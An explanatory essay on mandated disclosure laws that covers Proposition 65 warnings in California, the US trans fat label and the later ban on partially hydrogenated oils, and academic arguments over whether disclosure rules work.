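In November 1986, weeks after Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, California voters passed Proposition 65, which makes companies warn people directly instead of reporting quantities to an agency. Nearly two-thirds of voters supported it after a campaign that accused state officials of neglecting toxic pollution.

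California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) publishes a list of chemicals that the state considers known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. The list has about 900 chemicals, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). Evidence from animals can be enough to list a chemical. Starting a year after a chemical is listed, businesses with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to it. OEHHA's *Businesses and Proposition 65* explains that the warning can be a product label, a workplace sign or a newspaper notice.

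A business does not have to warn if it can show that exposure is low enough. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) gives the thresholds. For a carcinogen, the threshold is the dose that would cause one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is one-thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect. For lead, the state set the no-effect dose at 500 micrograms a day, so a product needs a warning if it exposes its user to more than half a microgram a day.

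The burden of proof favours the plaintiff, who has to show that a product exposes people to a listed chemical. The seller then has to prove that the exposure is below the threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that this abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty".

Anyone may sue on the public's behalf after giving the company and public prosecutors sixty days' notice, unless a prosecutor takes up the case. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and plaintiffs argue that every sale without a warning is a separate violation. On that view, a shop that sold 1,000 necklaces without a warning could owe $2.5 million. A private plaintiff keeps a quarter of any penalty and can recover lawyers' fees. Most companies settle for far less than the maximum. The state's attorney general sued the seafood seller Jayone over lead and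 cadmium, and the company agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees in a settlement covering nine products, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026).

Proposition 65 also bans businesses from knowingly discharging significant amounts of listed chemicals into sources of drinking water. Plaintiffs rarely use this ban because it is hard to trace a pollutant to one company, and because a full day's discharge from a factory may count as only one violation.

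### Lead in jewellery

A company can avoid the warning by reformulating its product so that the law no longer requires one. Reformulation can turn a warning law into something close to a product standard, as the case of cheap jewellery shows. Manufacturers used lead in place of silver and other costly metals, and children swallowed some of it when they sucked on the jewellery. No state or federal standard limited the lead.

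The Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, bought jewellery in shops and had it tested for lead. In 2004 the attorney general and two non-profit groups sued several large retailers for selling jewellery containing lead without warnings. The case ended in 2006 with a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. It required more than 100 manufacturers, distributors and retailers to reduce the lead in their jewellery, and did not let them add a warning instead. More than 120 other companies later signed because doing so protected them from further Proposition 65 suits over lead. Companies that did not sign were not bound by the limits, but they risked being sued.

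California's legislature wrote the same limits into a statute that year. This is clear documented use, since a committee report said the bill was meant to make the settlement's standards permanent statewide, and cited the state's tests of the jewellery in the case. The statute also applied to small businesses, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that a seller knew about the lead. When some manufacturers replaced lead with cadmium, which is also toxic, legislators restricted cadmium too.

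In 2006, around the time of the new law, a four-year-old in Minneapolis died of lead poisoning after swallowing a charm from his shoe. The scandal may have helped the bill pass, but it cannot explain the lawsuit, which began two years earlier, or the limits that resulted from it. The federal limit on lead in children's products is harder to credit to Proposition 65, because Congress passed it in 2008 after companies had recalled popular toys.

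Settlements still work like regulations. In the recent seafood cases, according to Regulatory Oversight, they set tougher terms for harvesters and processors with average annual profits above $500,000 than for smaller ones and for distributors, the kind of distinction an agency might draw in a rule.

### Whether exposure fell

Jennifer Ohayon of the Silent Spring Institute, a non-profit research group, conducted 32 interviews with business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. The institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* reports that companies consistently said they would rather remove a listed chemical than post a warning. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* adds that 63% said they had also reformulated products sold outside California. Scientific American noted that the sample included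 leading "green" cleaning brands. The companies were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they said against their products. The interviews are good evidence of how the law influences a company's decisions, but poor evidence of how much pollution or exposure it prevented.

The institute's other study, *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024), tracked 37 chemicals in blood and urine samples that a federal health survey collected between 1999 and 2016. California listed eleven of these chemicals during those years. For those eleven, the study compared the change in levels after listing in California with the change in the rest of the country. If warnings protected mainly Californians, levels should have fallen further in California.

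None of the eleven chemicals fell significantly more in California than elsewhere. After California listed bisphenol A (BPA), used in some plastics, levels were about a third lower in the state and about 40% lower elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 37 chemicals declined nationwide, whether or not California had listed them. The law may still have reduced exposure, because a company that changes its recipe for the whole country lowers exposure everywhere, and a comparison between states cannot detect that. But the comparison also cannot separate the effect of Proposition 65 from other causes, such as Congress's 2008 restrictions on phthalates, a family of plastic softeners.

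In a 2024 Silent Spring Institute press release, *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*, Knox attributes part of the national decline to Proposition 65. That is plausible, but the study does not establish it. Some of the research funding came from payments that companies had made in place of penalties in Proposition 65 cases.

Some companies seem to have replaced listed chemicals with similar ones. Between the last two rounds of the survey, median BPA levels fell by 15% while levels of bisphenol S (BPS), a common substitute, rose by 20%. Companies have had to warn about BPS only since the end of 2024. OEHHA is now reviewing a wider group of bisphenols for possible listing, according to JD Supra's *Prop 65 Roundup* (2026). Listing the group would make it harder for companies to keep switching from one bisphenol to another.

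An older comparison is more favourable to the law. Polsky and Schwarzman cite an Environmental Defense Fund analysis of the Toxics Release Inventory's first decade, which found that releases of Proposition 65 chemicals fell considerably more in California than nationally. Releases of the inventory's other chemicals showed no such difference. The analysis appeared in an article by Proposition 65's main author, David Roe, and relies on companies' own estimates of their releases. A 1987 California law on toxic air pollution may account for some of the difference.

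### Too many warnings, too many suits

Critics say that because warnings appear in so many shops, car parks and blocks of flats, people learn almost nothing from them about which risks matter. This may lead to disclosure fatigue, in which people see so many disclosures that they stop reading or acting on them. A company unsure whether it needs a warning has good reason to post one anyway, since a sign costs little and going without one can lead to a lawsuit.

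Supporters reply that only a small fraction of products carry a warning, and that businesses were always the main audience. Polsky and Schwarzman quote a former state enforcer, Edward Weil, who thinks people ignore a general sign on an office building but notice a lead warning on children's jewellery. These defences fit the evidence from companies better than the signs in car parks, where people often have no safer alternative and aren't told how large the risk is.

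OEHHA has tried to make the warnings more informative. For decades, a typical label said only that a product contained a chemical known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Since August 2018, the standard warning has had to name at least one chemical, say that the product "can expose you to" it, and give a state website address. Short-form warnings could still omit the chemical's name. OEHHA proposed ending this exception in October 2023, and the final rule took effect in January 2025, giving businesses three years to change their labels. Sellers have to find out what is in a product to name a chemical, so the change may discourage companies from adding warnings purely as a precaution against lawsuits.

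Litigation is still growing. Private enforcers filed a record 5,398 notices in 2024, up from 4,142 the year before, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. About forty enforcers filed all of them. Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025) counted 716 notices over lead in the third quarter of 2025. A third of that quarter's notices concerned BPS in receipt paper and stickers. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* reports that BPS accounted for nearly a fifth of notices over the whole year, and that two enforcers have sued hundreds of companies over it.

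The California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* page lists yearly summaries of settlement money only up to 2019. One legal handbook puts the total cost of reformulation and other compliance at perhaps $1 billion, but gives no source.

There would be little enforcement without private plaintiffs, since public prosecutors have brought only hundreds of the thousands of suits. Yet some private settlements have done nothing for public health. In 2024 a court approved one with the tuna company Bumble Bee over the attorney general's objection that it let exposure to mercury rise without requiring a warning. In another case a judge wrote that the lawyers' fees "appear to be excessive" but later approved them.

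The legislature responded with AB 2577, which became law on 27 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). The Assembly had passed an earlier version 77–0, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026). Under the new law, a private plaintiff must show that a settlement benefits the public, and a judge can review the fees separately while approving the rest of the settlement. The law should stop settlements like Bumble Bee's, but it won't reduce the number of warnings, because courts will presume that a settlement benefits the public if it adds a required warning.

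### The constitutional limit on warnings

The First Amendment restricts what a government can make a company say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to disclose that clients who lost might still owe court costs. Under the test courts take from this case, a state can compel a commercial statement that is purely factual and uncontroversial, if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome. If a warning fails this test, the state must meet a stricter one by showing that the warning directly advances a substantial public interest and burdens speech no more than necessary.

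California added glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, to its Proposition 65 list after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. The EPA disagreed and in 2019 called a cancer warning on glyphosate a "false claim". A state appeals court upheld the listing, but in 2020 a federal judge barred California from requiring the warning. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling two to one in 2023, even though the state had offered wording that mentioned the EPA's view. Glyphosate is still on the list, but sellers do not have to warn about it.

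A federal district court reached a similar result in 2025 on acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy foods. The state had listed it based on animal studies. *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*, from Steptoe, a law firm critical of the warnings, stresses the lack of proof in humans. The court held that a warning about acrylamide in food was controversial because scientists disagreed, and permanently barred the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring it. California appealed in June 2025, and mediation was scheduled for February 2026, according to LexBlog.

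These rulings matter most where the science is unsettled. They do not threaten warnings about lead, whose harm to people is well established. But lawmakers often choose disclosure when the science is unsettled, because they lack the evidence for a ban. Challenges to AI transparency laws raise the same problem.

### What later rule-makers used

A Proposition 65 warning is of little use to regulators because it omits the amount of the chemical in the product. Later rule-makers have relied mostly on the state's list of chemicals, the science behind it and the evidence from lawsuits. Polsky and Schwarzman have collected the best examples, but Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state, and they call their article "intentionally lopsided". Their examples therefore show what the law can do but can't be used to estimate how often it does so.

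Outside jewellery, the strongest evidence that Proposition 65 led to stricter rules comes from workplace safety. In 2007 OEHHA compared the Proposition 65 list with California's limits on chemicals in workplace air. It found 44 carcinogens and five reproductive toxicants that were present in workplaces but had no limit. State regulators then set limits for several of them, including the solvents NMP and 1-bromopropane. For another chemical, 1,4-dioxane, regulators based the limit on a cancer estimate that OEHHA had produced for Proposition 65, according to the rulemaking file.

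The link to limits on phthalates in toys is weaker. Committee reports on California's 2007 law cited the Proposition 65 listings, and OEHHA answered the governor's scientific questions before he signed it. Congress adopted the same limits for the same six phthalates in 2008. But the European Union had already restricted those six at the same concentration in 2005, and two of them were not on the Proposition 65 list when California acted. The listings probably helped persuade American politicians to adopt limits that came from Europe.

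Proposition 65's ban on discharging listed chemicals into sources of drinking water led to a state ban on lead wheel weights, which mechanics clip to car wheels for balance. The weights fall off, traffic grinds them up and rain washes the lead into rivers. In 2008 the Center for Environmental Health used the discharge ban against four large manufacturers, which quickly agreed in a settlement to phase out lead. The manufacturers then urged the legislature to ban lead weights for everyone, because they feared losing sales to Chinese competitors that the settlement did not bind. California passed the ban in 2009, and nine other states copied it. The EPA agreed in 2009 to begin work on a national ban but had still not proposed one by 2020.

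## Nutrition labels and the end of trans fat in US food, 1990 to 2021

### A fat the label left out

Unlike a Proposition 65 warning, the nutrition label on American packaged food gives amounts per serving, so shoppers, rival manufacturers and regulators can compare products. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made the label compulsory and let FDA, which regulates most food, add nutrients to it if the information would help people eat healthily. The main rules, which FDA completed in 1993, required companies to list total fat and saturated fat, but not trans fat.

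Most trans fat came from partially hydrogenated oils. Manufacturers make these by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil and stopping before the reaction is complete, which makes the oil firmer and slower to spoil. It also gives many of the fat molecules a straighter shape, called "trans". Food companies had used the oils in margarine, shortening and baked goods since the 1940s, and used more of them from the 1960s as health experts warned against animal fats. Some campaigners welcomed the change. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, described trans fats as "more healthful" in a 1988 report on saturated fat, as Minton (2014) noted in a comment to FDA on its proposed ban.

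Evidence that trans fat was harmful appeared in 1990. In a trial described in *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, 59 healthy people ate three diets for three weeks each. The diets differed mainly in which fat supplied a tenth of the calories. Compared with oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil, trans fat raised LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk. But at a tenth of calories, participants ate about five times as much trans fat as the average American adult got from partially hydrogenated oils. In 1993 the FDA decided that scientists still disagreed too much to justify listing trans fat on the label.

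Later studies removed most of the doubt. Trials at lower doses found proportionately smaller effects on cholesterol, with no sign of a safe dose. Other researchers followed almost 140,000 people and recorded nearly 5,000 heart attacks and similar events. FDA reported in the Federal Register (2015) that the risk of coronary heart disease was 23% higher for every extra 2% of calories people got from trans fat instead of carbohydrate.

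### Twelve years for one line

CSPI petitioned FDA in February 1994 to count trans fat as saturated fat on the label. FDA did not propose a rule until November 1999. In 2001 the White House budget office wrote to urge FDA to move faster, and in 2002 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended eating as little trans fat as possible. FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003) required companies to list trans fat on its own line from 1 January 2006, almost twelve years after the petition.

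FDA had also proposed a footnote saying "Intake of trans fat should be as low as possible." Most commenters opposed it, and one submitted an online survey that tested its effect. Respondents compared a food containing 14 grams of saturated fat and no trans fat with one containing 7 grams of saturated fat and 2 grams of trans fat. The survey treated the second as healthier because it had less of the two fats combined. The share of respondents who picked the first food as healthier rose from 12% without the footnote to 39% with it. FDA dropped the footnote and had no scientific basis for setting a daily limit, so the label listed grams of trans fat without indicating how much was too much.

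The FDA expected change to come from manufacturers as well as shoppers. It noted that companies had reformulated many foods after the 1993 rules, and that some margarine makers had already cut trans fat. On its web page, the agency forecast a modest benefit, estimating that within three years of taking effect, the new trans fat line would prevent 250 to 500 deaths a year.

### How far trans fat fell

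In 2003 FDA estimated that the average adult ate 4.6 grams of trans fat a day from partially hydrogenated oils. FDA's *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013) put the average for everyone aged two and over at 1.3 grams in 2010 and 1.0 gram in 2012. The 2012 figure is 78% lower than the 2003 estimate, although the two are based on different data and age groups.

Blood tests from a national health survey support the estimates. USDA Economic Research Service's *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell* reports a 52.5% decline between 1999–2000 and 2009–2010. Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, found a 61.9% decline among children and adolescents. Blood levels should fall by a smaller percentage than FDA's figures because people also get trans fat from meat and milk, about 1.2 grams a day for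 adults in 2003. If that amount stayed the same, total intake fell 57% by 2010, from 5.8 grams a day to 2.5 grams, which is close to the blood results.

Companies achieved much of this by changing their recipes. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, a study of policy options for England, cites a US market analysis of processed foods from 2007 to 2011. Manufacturers reduced trans fat in 66% of the products, and average content fell by 49%. It fell by 30% in the first year, but by an average of only about 10% a year over the next three. The label's effect was weakening, probably because companies had made the easy changes first.

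Manufacturers faced other pressures besides the label. The science was in the news, and in 2003 a California lawyer sued Kraft over the trans fat in Oreos. Two blood surveys taken ten years apart cannot separate the label's effect from these other influences. Restaurants offer a rough comparison, because the same news reached them but they did not have to label their food. In 2005 New York City asked its restaurants to stop using oils containing trans fat, and a year later about half still used them. By then many makers of packaged food had changed their recipes. The contrast suggests that the label mattered, though small restaurants also have less technical expertise than food companies and less of a brand to protect.

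### Bans in restaurants

New York and other cities banned trans fat in restaurants because restaurant food had no labels, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Removing Trans Fats from Restaurant Menus Associated with Drop in Heart Attacks* (2017). New York's Board of Health approved the city's ban in December 2006, and the last stage took effect in July 2008. CSPI's campaign timeline, *Artificial Trans Fat*, lists New York as the first American city to remove trans fat from restaurants and California, which passed its law in 2008, as the first state.

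The New York ban worked quickly. The FDA reported that 98% of the city's restaurants were not using the oils by 2008, up from 50% in 2005. Researchers who examined almost 15,000 fast-food purchases found that average trans fat fell from 2.9 grams in 2007 to 0.5 grams in 2009, while saturated fat rose slightly, according to NEJM Clinician.

Only some counties in New York State adopted bans, and at different times, so economists could compare death rates as the bans spread. Restrepo and Rieger studied eleven counties with bans, including the five that make up New York City, in *Do trans-fat bans save lives?* (2014). In *Trans fat and cardiovascular disease mortality* (2016), they estimated that the bans cut deaths from cardiovascular disease by 4.5%, or 13 a year per 100,000 people. Eric Brandt and colleagues compared hospital admissions in the same eleven counties with those in 25 counties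 without bans. Three or more years after a ban, admissions for heart attack and stroke had fallen by an additional 6.2%, according to Live Science's *Trans Fat Ban Tied to Fewer Heart Attacks and Strokes*.

Both studies depend heavily on New York City, so they are less independent than they look. The city had other health policies in the same years, including a 2008 requirement that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The estimated effects are also large. FDA later calculated that removing the last gram a day of trans fat from the whole food supply would prevent between 0.1% and 6.0% of coronary heart disease cases, depending on the method. People were eating more trans fat than that when the restaurant bans began, but the bans covered only part of their diet. The studies are therefore better evidence that the bans saved lives than of how many they saved.

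### When zero did not mean zero

Companies had to declare any amount of trans fat below 0.5 grams per serving as zero. FDA had adopted the same cutoff in 1993 for foods advertised as free of saturated fat, after a commenter pointed out that laboratories could not accurately measure much smaller amounts.

Because labels rounded small amounts down to zero, a person could eat a good deal of trans fat without seeing it listed. Someone who ate five servings a day of foods with 0.4 grams each would eat 2 grams, twice FDA's 2012 estimate of the average, while every label showed zero. Those 2 grams supply about 0.9% of the calories in a 2,000-calorie diet, enough to raise the risk of heart disease by roughly 10% if the link found in the long-term studies is causal.

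Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, examined 4,340 best-selling products. They found partially hydrogenated oils in 391, of which 330 declared zero grams of trans fat. Among cookies, for example, 76 of the 218 kinds contained the oils, and 68 of those 76 declared zero. Shoppers could discover the oils only by finding "partially hydrogenated" in the list of ingredients. *Evaluating Trans‐Fatty Acids Labelling in Packaged Foods Sold in Brazil* also found in 2020 that 24.1% of foods labelled as having zero grams listed ingredients that could contain industrial trans fat.

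The cutoff gave manufacturers a reason to reduce trans fat to just under half a gram, but little reason to go further. It also made the label less useful to FDA, which used laboratory measurements to estimate how much trans fat people ate from most foods that declared zero but contained the oils. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use food labels to illustrate how hard it is to enforce accurate disclosure. They expect the problem to be worse for AI training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.

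### From the label to a ban

CSPI asked FDA in 2004 to ban partially hydrogenated oils. It extrapolated from the agency's own estimate of the label's benefits to argue that replacing the oils completely could save more than 22,000 lives a year. Fred Kummerow, a University of Illinois scientist who had studied trans fat for decades, filed a second petition in 2009. FDA did not answer it, and he sued in August 2013. Three months later the agency announced its tentative decision against the oils.

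FDA needed no new law to restrict partially hydrogenated oils. A company must get approval for a food additive unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe. Food companies had decided for themselves that the common partially hydrogenated oils met this standard because the oils had been in use before 1958. A substance loses this status if the expert consensus ends, and in June 2015 FDA issued a final order that there was no longer a consensus that the oils were safe. Companies could still apply for approval of a particular use, but they would have to show that it was safe.

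The order set a deadline of 18 June 2018. That year FDA rejected an industry petition to keep some minor uses, but gave companies another year to phase them out. Food made before the deadlines could stay on sale longer, in some cases until 1 January 2021. FDA later removed the remaining references to the oils from its regulations on foods such as peanut butter and canned tuna.

### What the label contributed

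FDA's documents show that it used the label data, though not as the legal basis for the ban. It combined label figures with sales data and laboratory tests to estimate how much trans fat people still ate and which foods it came from. But the legal question was whether experts agreed that the oils were safe, and FDA wrote that the intake estimate "was not the basis for this determination". The evidence on cholesterol and heart disease did not depend on the labels.

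Reformulation made a ban more practical. In 2013 FDA could point to frozen potatoes and breaded foods that companies now made without the oils. Shoppers could already choose cookies, frozen pizza and microwave popcorn with less trans fat. Only a few foods, such as ready-to-use frosting and stick margarine, had few or no alternatives. Clapp and colleagues also found comparable products without the oils in every category they examined. When FDA gave companies three years to comply, it cited the "changes we have already seen in the market". This shows that FDA used the market changes the label had brought about, but not that it used the figures printed on the label.

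A ban was also cheaper by then, because manufacturers had already paid to remove most of the trans fat. FDA estimated in 2015 that removing the rest would cost $6.2 billion over twenty years and bring benefits worth $140 billion, with a range of $11 billion to $440 billion for the benefits. Industry's reliance on the oils was not a legal ground for keeping them on the market, so the lower cost probably mattered more to the politics of the ban than to its legal justification. Companies that had already reformulated had less reason to fight the ban, and most of the 6,000 comments supported at least part of the plan.

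The work of writing the label rule was also useful for the later ban. To justify the rule, FDA had to review the evidence on heart disease and state publicly that trans fat was harmful. In 2015 it used four methods to estimate how many lives a ban would save, and it had developed two of them for the label.

Some opponents told FDA that better labels and consumer education would deal with the problem without a ban, and others proposed voluntary cuts. FDA acknowledged that the label had greatly reduced trans fat but answered that it could not legally leave an ingredient on the market once experts no longer agreed it was safe.

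Denmark nearly eliminated industrial trans fat without relying on labels first. In 2003, the year the FDA issued its label rule, the Danish government limited it to 2% of the fat in food. Some forty countries now have binding limits, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*. Canada moved more slowly, as the United States did. It required labels in 2005, set voluntary targets in 2007 and banned trans fat later. All three countries had the same scientific evidence, so it is the best explanation for why they acted at all.

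Kummerow's lawsuit may explain the timing of FDA's announcement, but it probably did not start the process. The agency had reviewed the health evidence again and produced a new intake estimate in 2010, three years before he sued. CSPI's petition and the local bans had also kept attention on trans fat. The label most likely helped by making a national ban easier to carry out and harder to oppose.

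Requiring a label first also delayed the ban. FDA cited an estimate that removing the remaining oils would prevent 3,000 to 7,000 coronary deaths a year, though its own most cautious calculation was 490. On any of these figures, people died because the United States took until 2018 to do what Denmark had done in 2003. It is less clear that FDA could have imposed a ban in 2003, when companies had fewer substitutes and the agency had only just decided to require a label.

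### Calories, salt and sugar

Trans fat is the most favourable case for food labels. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of labels on packaged food, menus and other displays. Labels reduced the trans fat in products by 64%, though this estimate came from only three studies. They reduced sodium by 9% and did not significantly change the calories or saturated fat in products. People who saw labels consumed about 7% fewer calories. Manufacturers can replace partially hydrogenated oils without most customers noticing, but people quickly taste the difference when salt or sugar is removed.

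Calorie counts on menus have had a small effect. The Affordable Care Act's requirement, which covers chains with at least twenty outlets, took effect in May 2018. Joshua Petimar and colleagues studied 104 fast-food restaurants in the southern states that had started posting calories a year before the requirement took effect. The average purchase fell by 60 calories, or 4%, but most of the reduction disappeared within a year. In 2021 Anna Grummon and colleagues found that large chains did not change the calories in their existing dishes after the national rule, but that new dishes had about 25% fewer calories than those introduced before it. A 2025 Cochrane review combined the best available trials and found that labels reduced calories by 1.8%, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Congress has not followed the menu law with a limit on calories.

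Nutrition labels have had to list sodium since 1994, yet Americans still eat about 3,400 milligrams a day, above the recommended limit of 2,300. The Institute of Medicine recommended binding limits on salt in 2010, but FDA instead set voluntary targets for food companies in October 2021. The argument used to end partially hydrogenated oils in food is hard to apply to salt, because people need some sodium and experts do not regard every use of it as unsafe.

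A 2016 FDA rule required nutrition labels to include a line for added sugar, starting in January 2020 for large manufacturers and a year later for small ones. The federal government has not since limited sugar in food sold to the public. The Department of Agriculture did limit added sugar in school breakfast cereals, yogurt and flavoured milk from July 2025. Schools can check that products meet these limits by reading the label, so disclosure has helped the government set conditions on the food it pays for.

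In January 2025 FDA proposed another label, for the front of the package, that would show whether a food is low, medium or high in saturated fat, sodium and added sugar. The trans fat line gave shoppers no such guidance. FDA took comments until July 2025. The proposal would change how companies present figures they already have to print, but it would not limit any of the three nutrients.

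## The case that mandated disclosure fails, and the replies, 2000s to the present

### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument

The trans fat label could work with few attentive shoppers because manufacturers changed their recipes. Most disclosure laws depend more on their readers, and the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that this is why they usually fail. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), they searched the statutes of three states and found several hundred disclosure requirements for pawnshops, dog breeders, immigration consultants and many other businesses. They published the article in a law review in 2011 and a book on the same theme in 2014. Their critique covers all laws that make a company or professional give people standard information to help them choose, but not reports that only a government agency sees.

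The case against mandated disclosure starts with how people make unfamiliar decisions. Someone choosing a mortgage or considering an operation seldom wants data to analyse and would rather have advice from a friend or an expert. Many insurance customers listen to the explanations the law requires and then ask the agent to pick the policy.

People who do want to decide for themselves soon have too much to read. Minnesota once distributed a sixteen-page report card that compared 38 health plans on 20 measures, and consumers found it cumbersome. Even the short warnings that American police give suspects before questioning average 96 words, while one researcher estimated that people can take in fewer than 75. People also have to divide their attention among all the notices they receive, however well written each one is, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the accumulation problem. Legislators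 vote on disclosure laws one at a time, so they rarely consider how much they are asking people to read in total.

Lawmakers keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the government almost nothing and offend few people. The Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their interest rates and fees. Companies seldom resist hard, since the alternative may be stricter regulation. When a disclosure law fails, its supporters can blame the wording of the notice and ask for a better one. Decades of compulsory loan disclosures did not prevent the reckless mortgage lending that led to the 2008 financial crisis, yet many reformers still make improved disclosures central to their proposals.

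Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that mandated disclosure crowds out binding rules, partly through the courts. An American judge can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, but usually only if there was also a problem with how the contract was made, such as a hidden term. A seller who has disclosed the term as the law requires can reply that it was not hidden. Like other sceptics, they also expect lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law to regard their work as finished. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to "bite the bullet" and decide which problems need a meaningful regulatory response.

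These critics offer no data on how often disclosure has prevented a stricter law, and the American record is mixed. In 1977 Congress considered a disclosure law on foreign bribes but passed a ban instead. The FDA required trans fat labeling in 2003 and took twelve more years to order partially hydrogenated oils out of food, which looks more like delay than prevention.

### What people read

The best-known figure on the burden of reading comes from McDonald and Cranor's 2008 paper, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. The privacy policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of about 2,500 words, which would take ten minutes to read at an assumed 250 words a minute. McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours, or about 40 minutes a day. They valued that time at $781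 billion a year nationwide. All online advertising in the United States brought in about $21 billion in 2007.

The number of sites is the weakest part of the calculation, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. Few people would need to read every policy, since many sites collect nothing that worries them. But even a much lower estimate would mean more reading than most people would tolerate. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would take 154 hours.

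Economists have a reason to think that contract terms can be good even if most buyers don't read them. If enough buyers read a contract and refuse to buy when its terms are bad, a seller who cannot tell them apart from other buyers has to offer good terms to everyone. In one theoretical example, about a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

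Such a small number of readers has almost no influence on a seller. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, earns $30 from each, and could add a fairer term for $1 per customer. If 0.2% of them read the licence and all of those leave over the missing term, the company loses $6,000. Adding the term would cost it $100,000. An earlier version of the study made a similar calculation for a promise of maintenance and support, and found that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer one. Making the terms easier to find does not help much, since *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that the prominence of a licence agreement had little effect on how many people read it.

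These results show that disclosure alone is unlikely to give software buyers much power over the terms. They do not prove that the terms are bad, because a company may still treat customers fairly to protect its reputation.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice that goes unread does no direct harm, but one that people read can leave them worse off, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They studied conflicts of interest that professionals often have to disclose, such as a doctor's consulting contract with the maker of a drug she prescribes.

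Cain's doctoral dissertation describes their first experiment. The researchers recruited 147 students and asked some of them to estimate the value of six jars of coins, which they saw briefly from a distance. The jars held $18.16 on average. The other students acted as advisers and could examine the jars closely. All estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, the advice sheet disclosed in large type that the adviser earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

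| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their figures by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure, so they did not fully correct for the exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt free to mislead people who had received a warning, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

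The typical error grew under disclosure, even though the average estimate, shown in the middle row of the table, was almost exactly right. The accurate average was partly luck, because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Individual guesses were more scattered. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated house prices with much better information, and disclosure had a similar effect on what they earned.

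Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of these studies. In the first, advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned the true values. In the second, people could punish an adviser for bad advice, and in the third, researchers reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Advisers often knew a figure was false when they gave it, and in the second study the system penalised every bad adviser whose client chose to impose sanctions. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and a patient can rarely prove otherwise.

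That is a fair objection to relying on these results in a doctor's surgery. But an agency that can inspect a company's records and impose fines is closer to the position the experiments created.

### The replies

Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The critics' earlier draft had said that they did not think all disclosure must fail. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the book overreaches and ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

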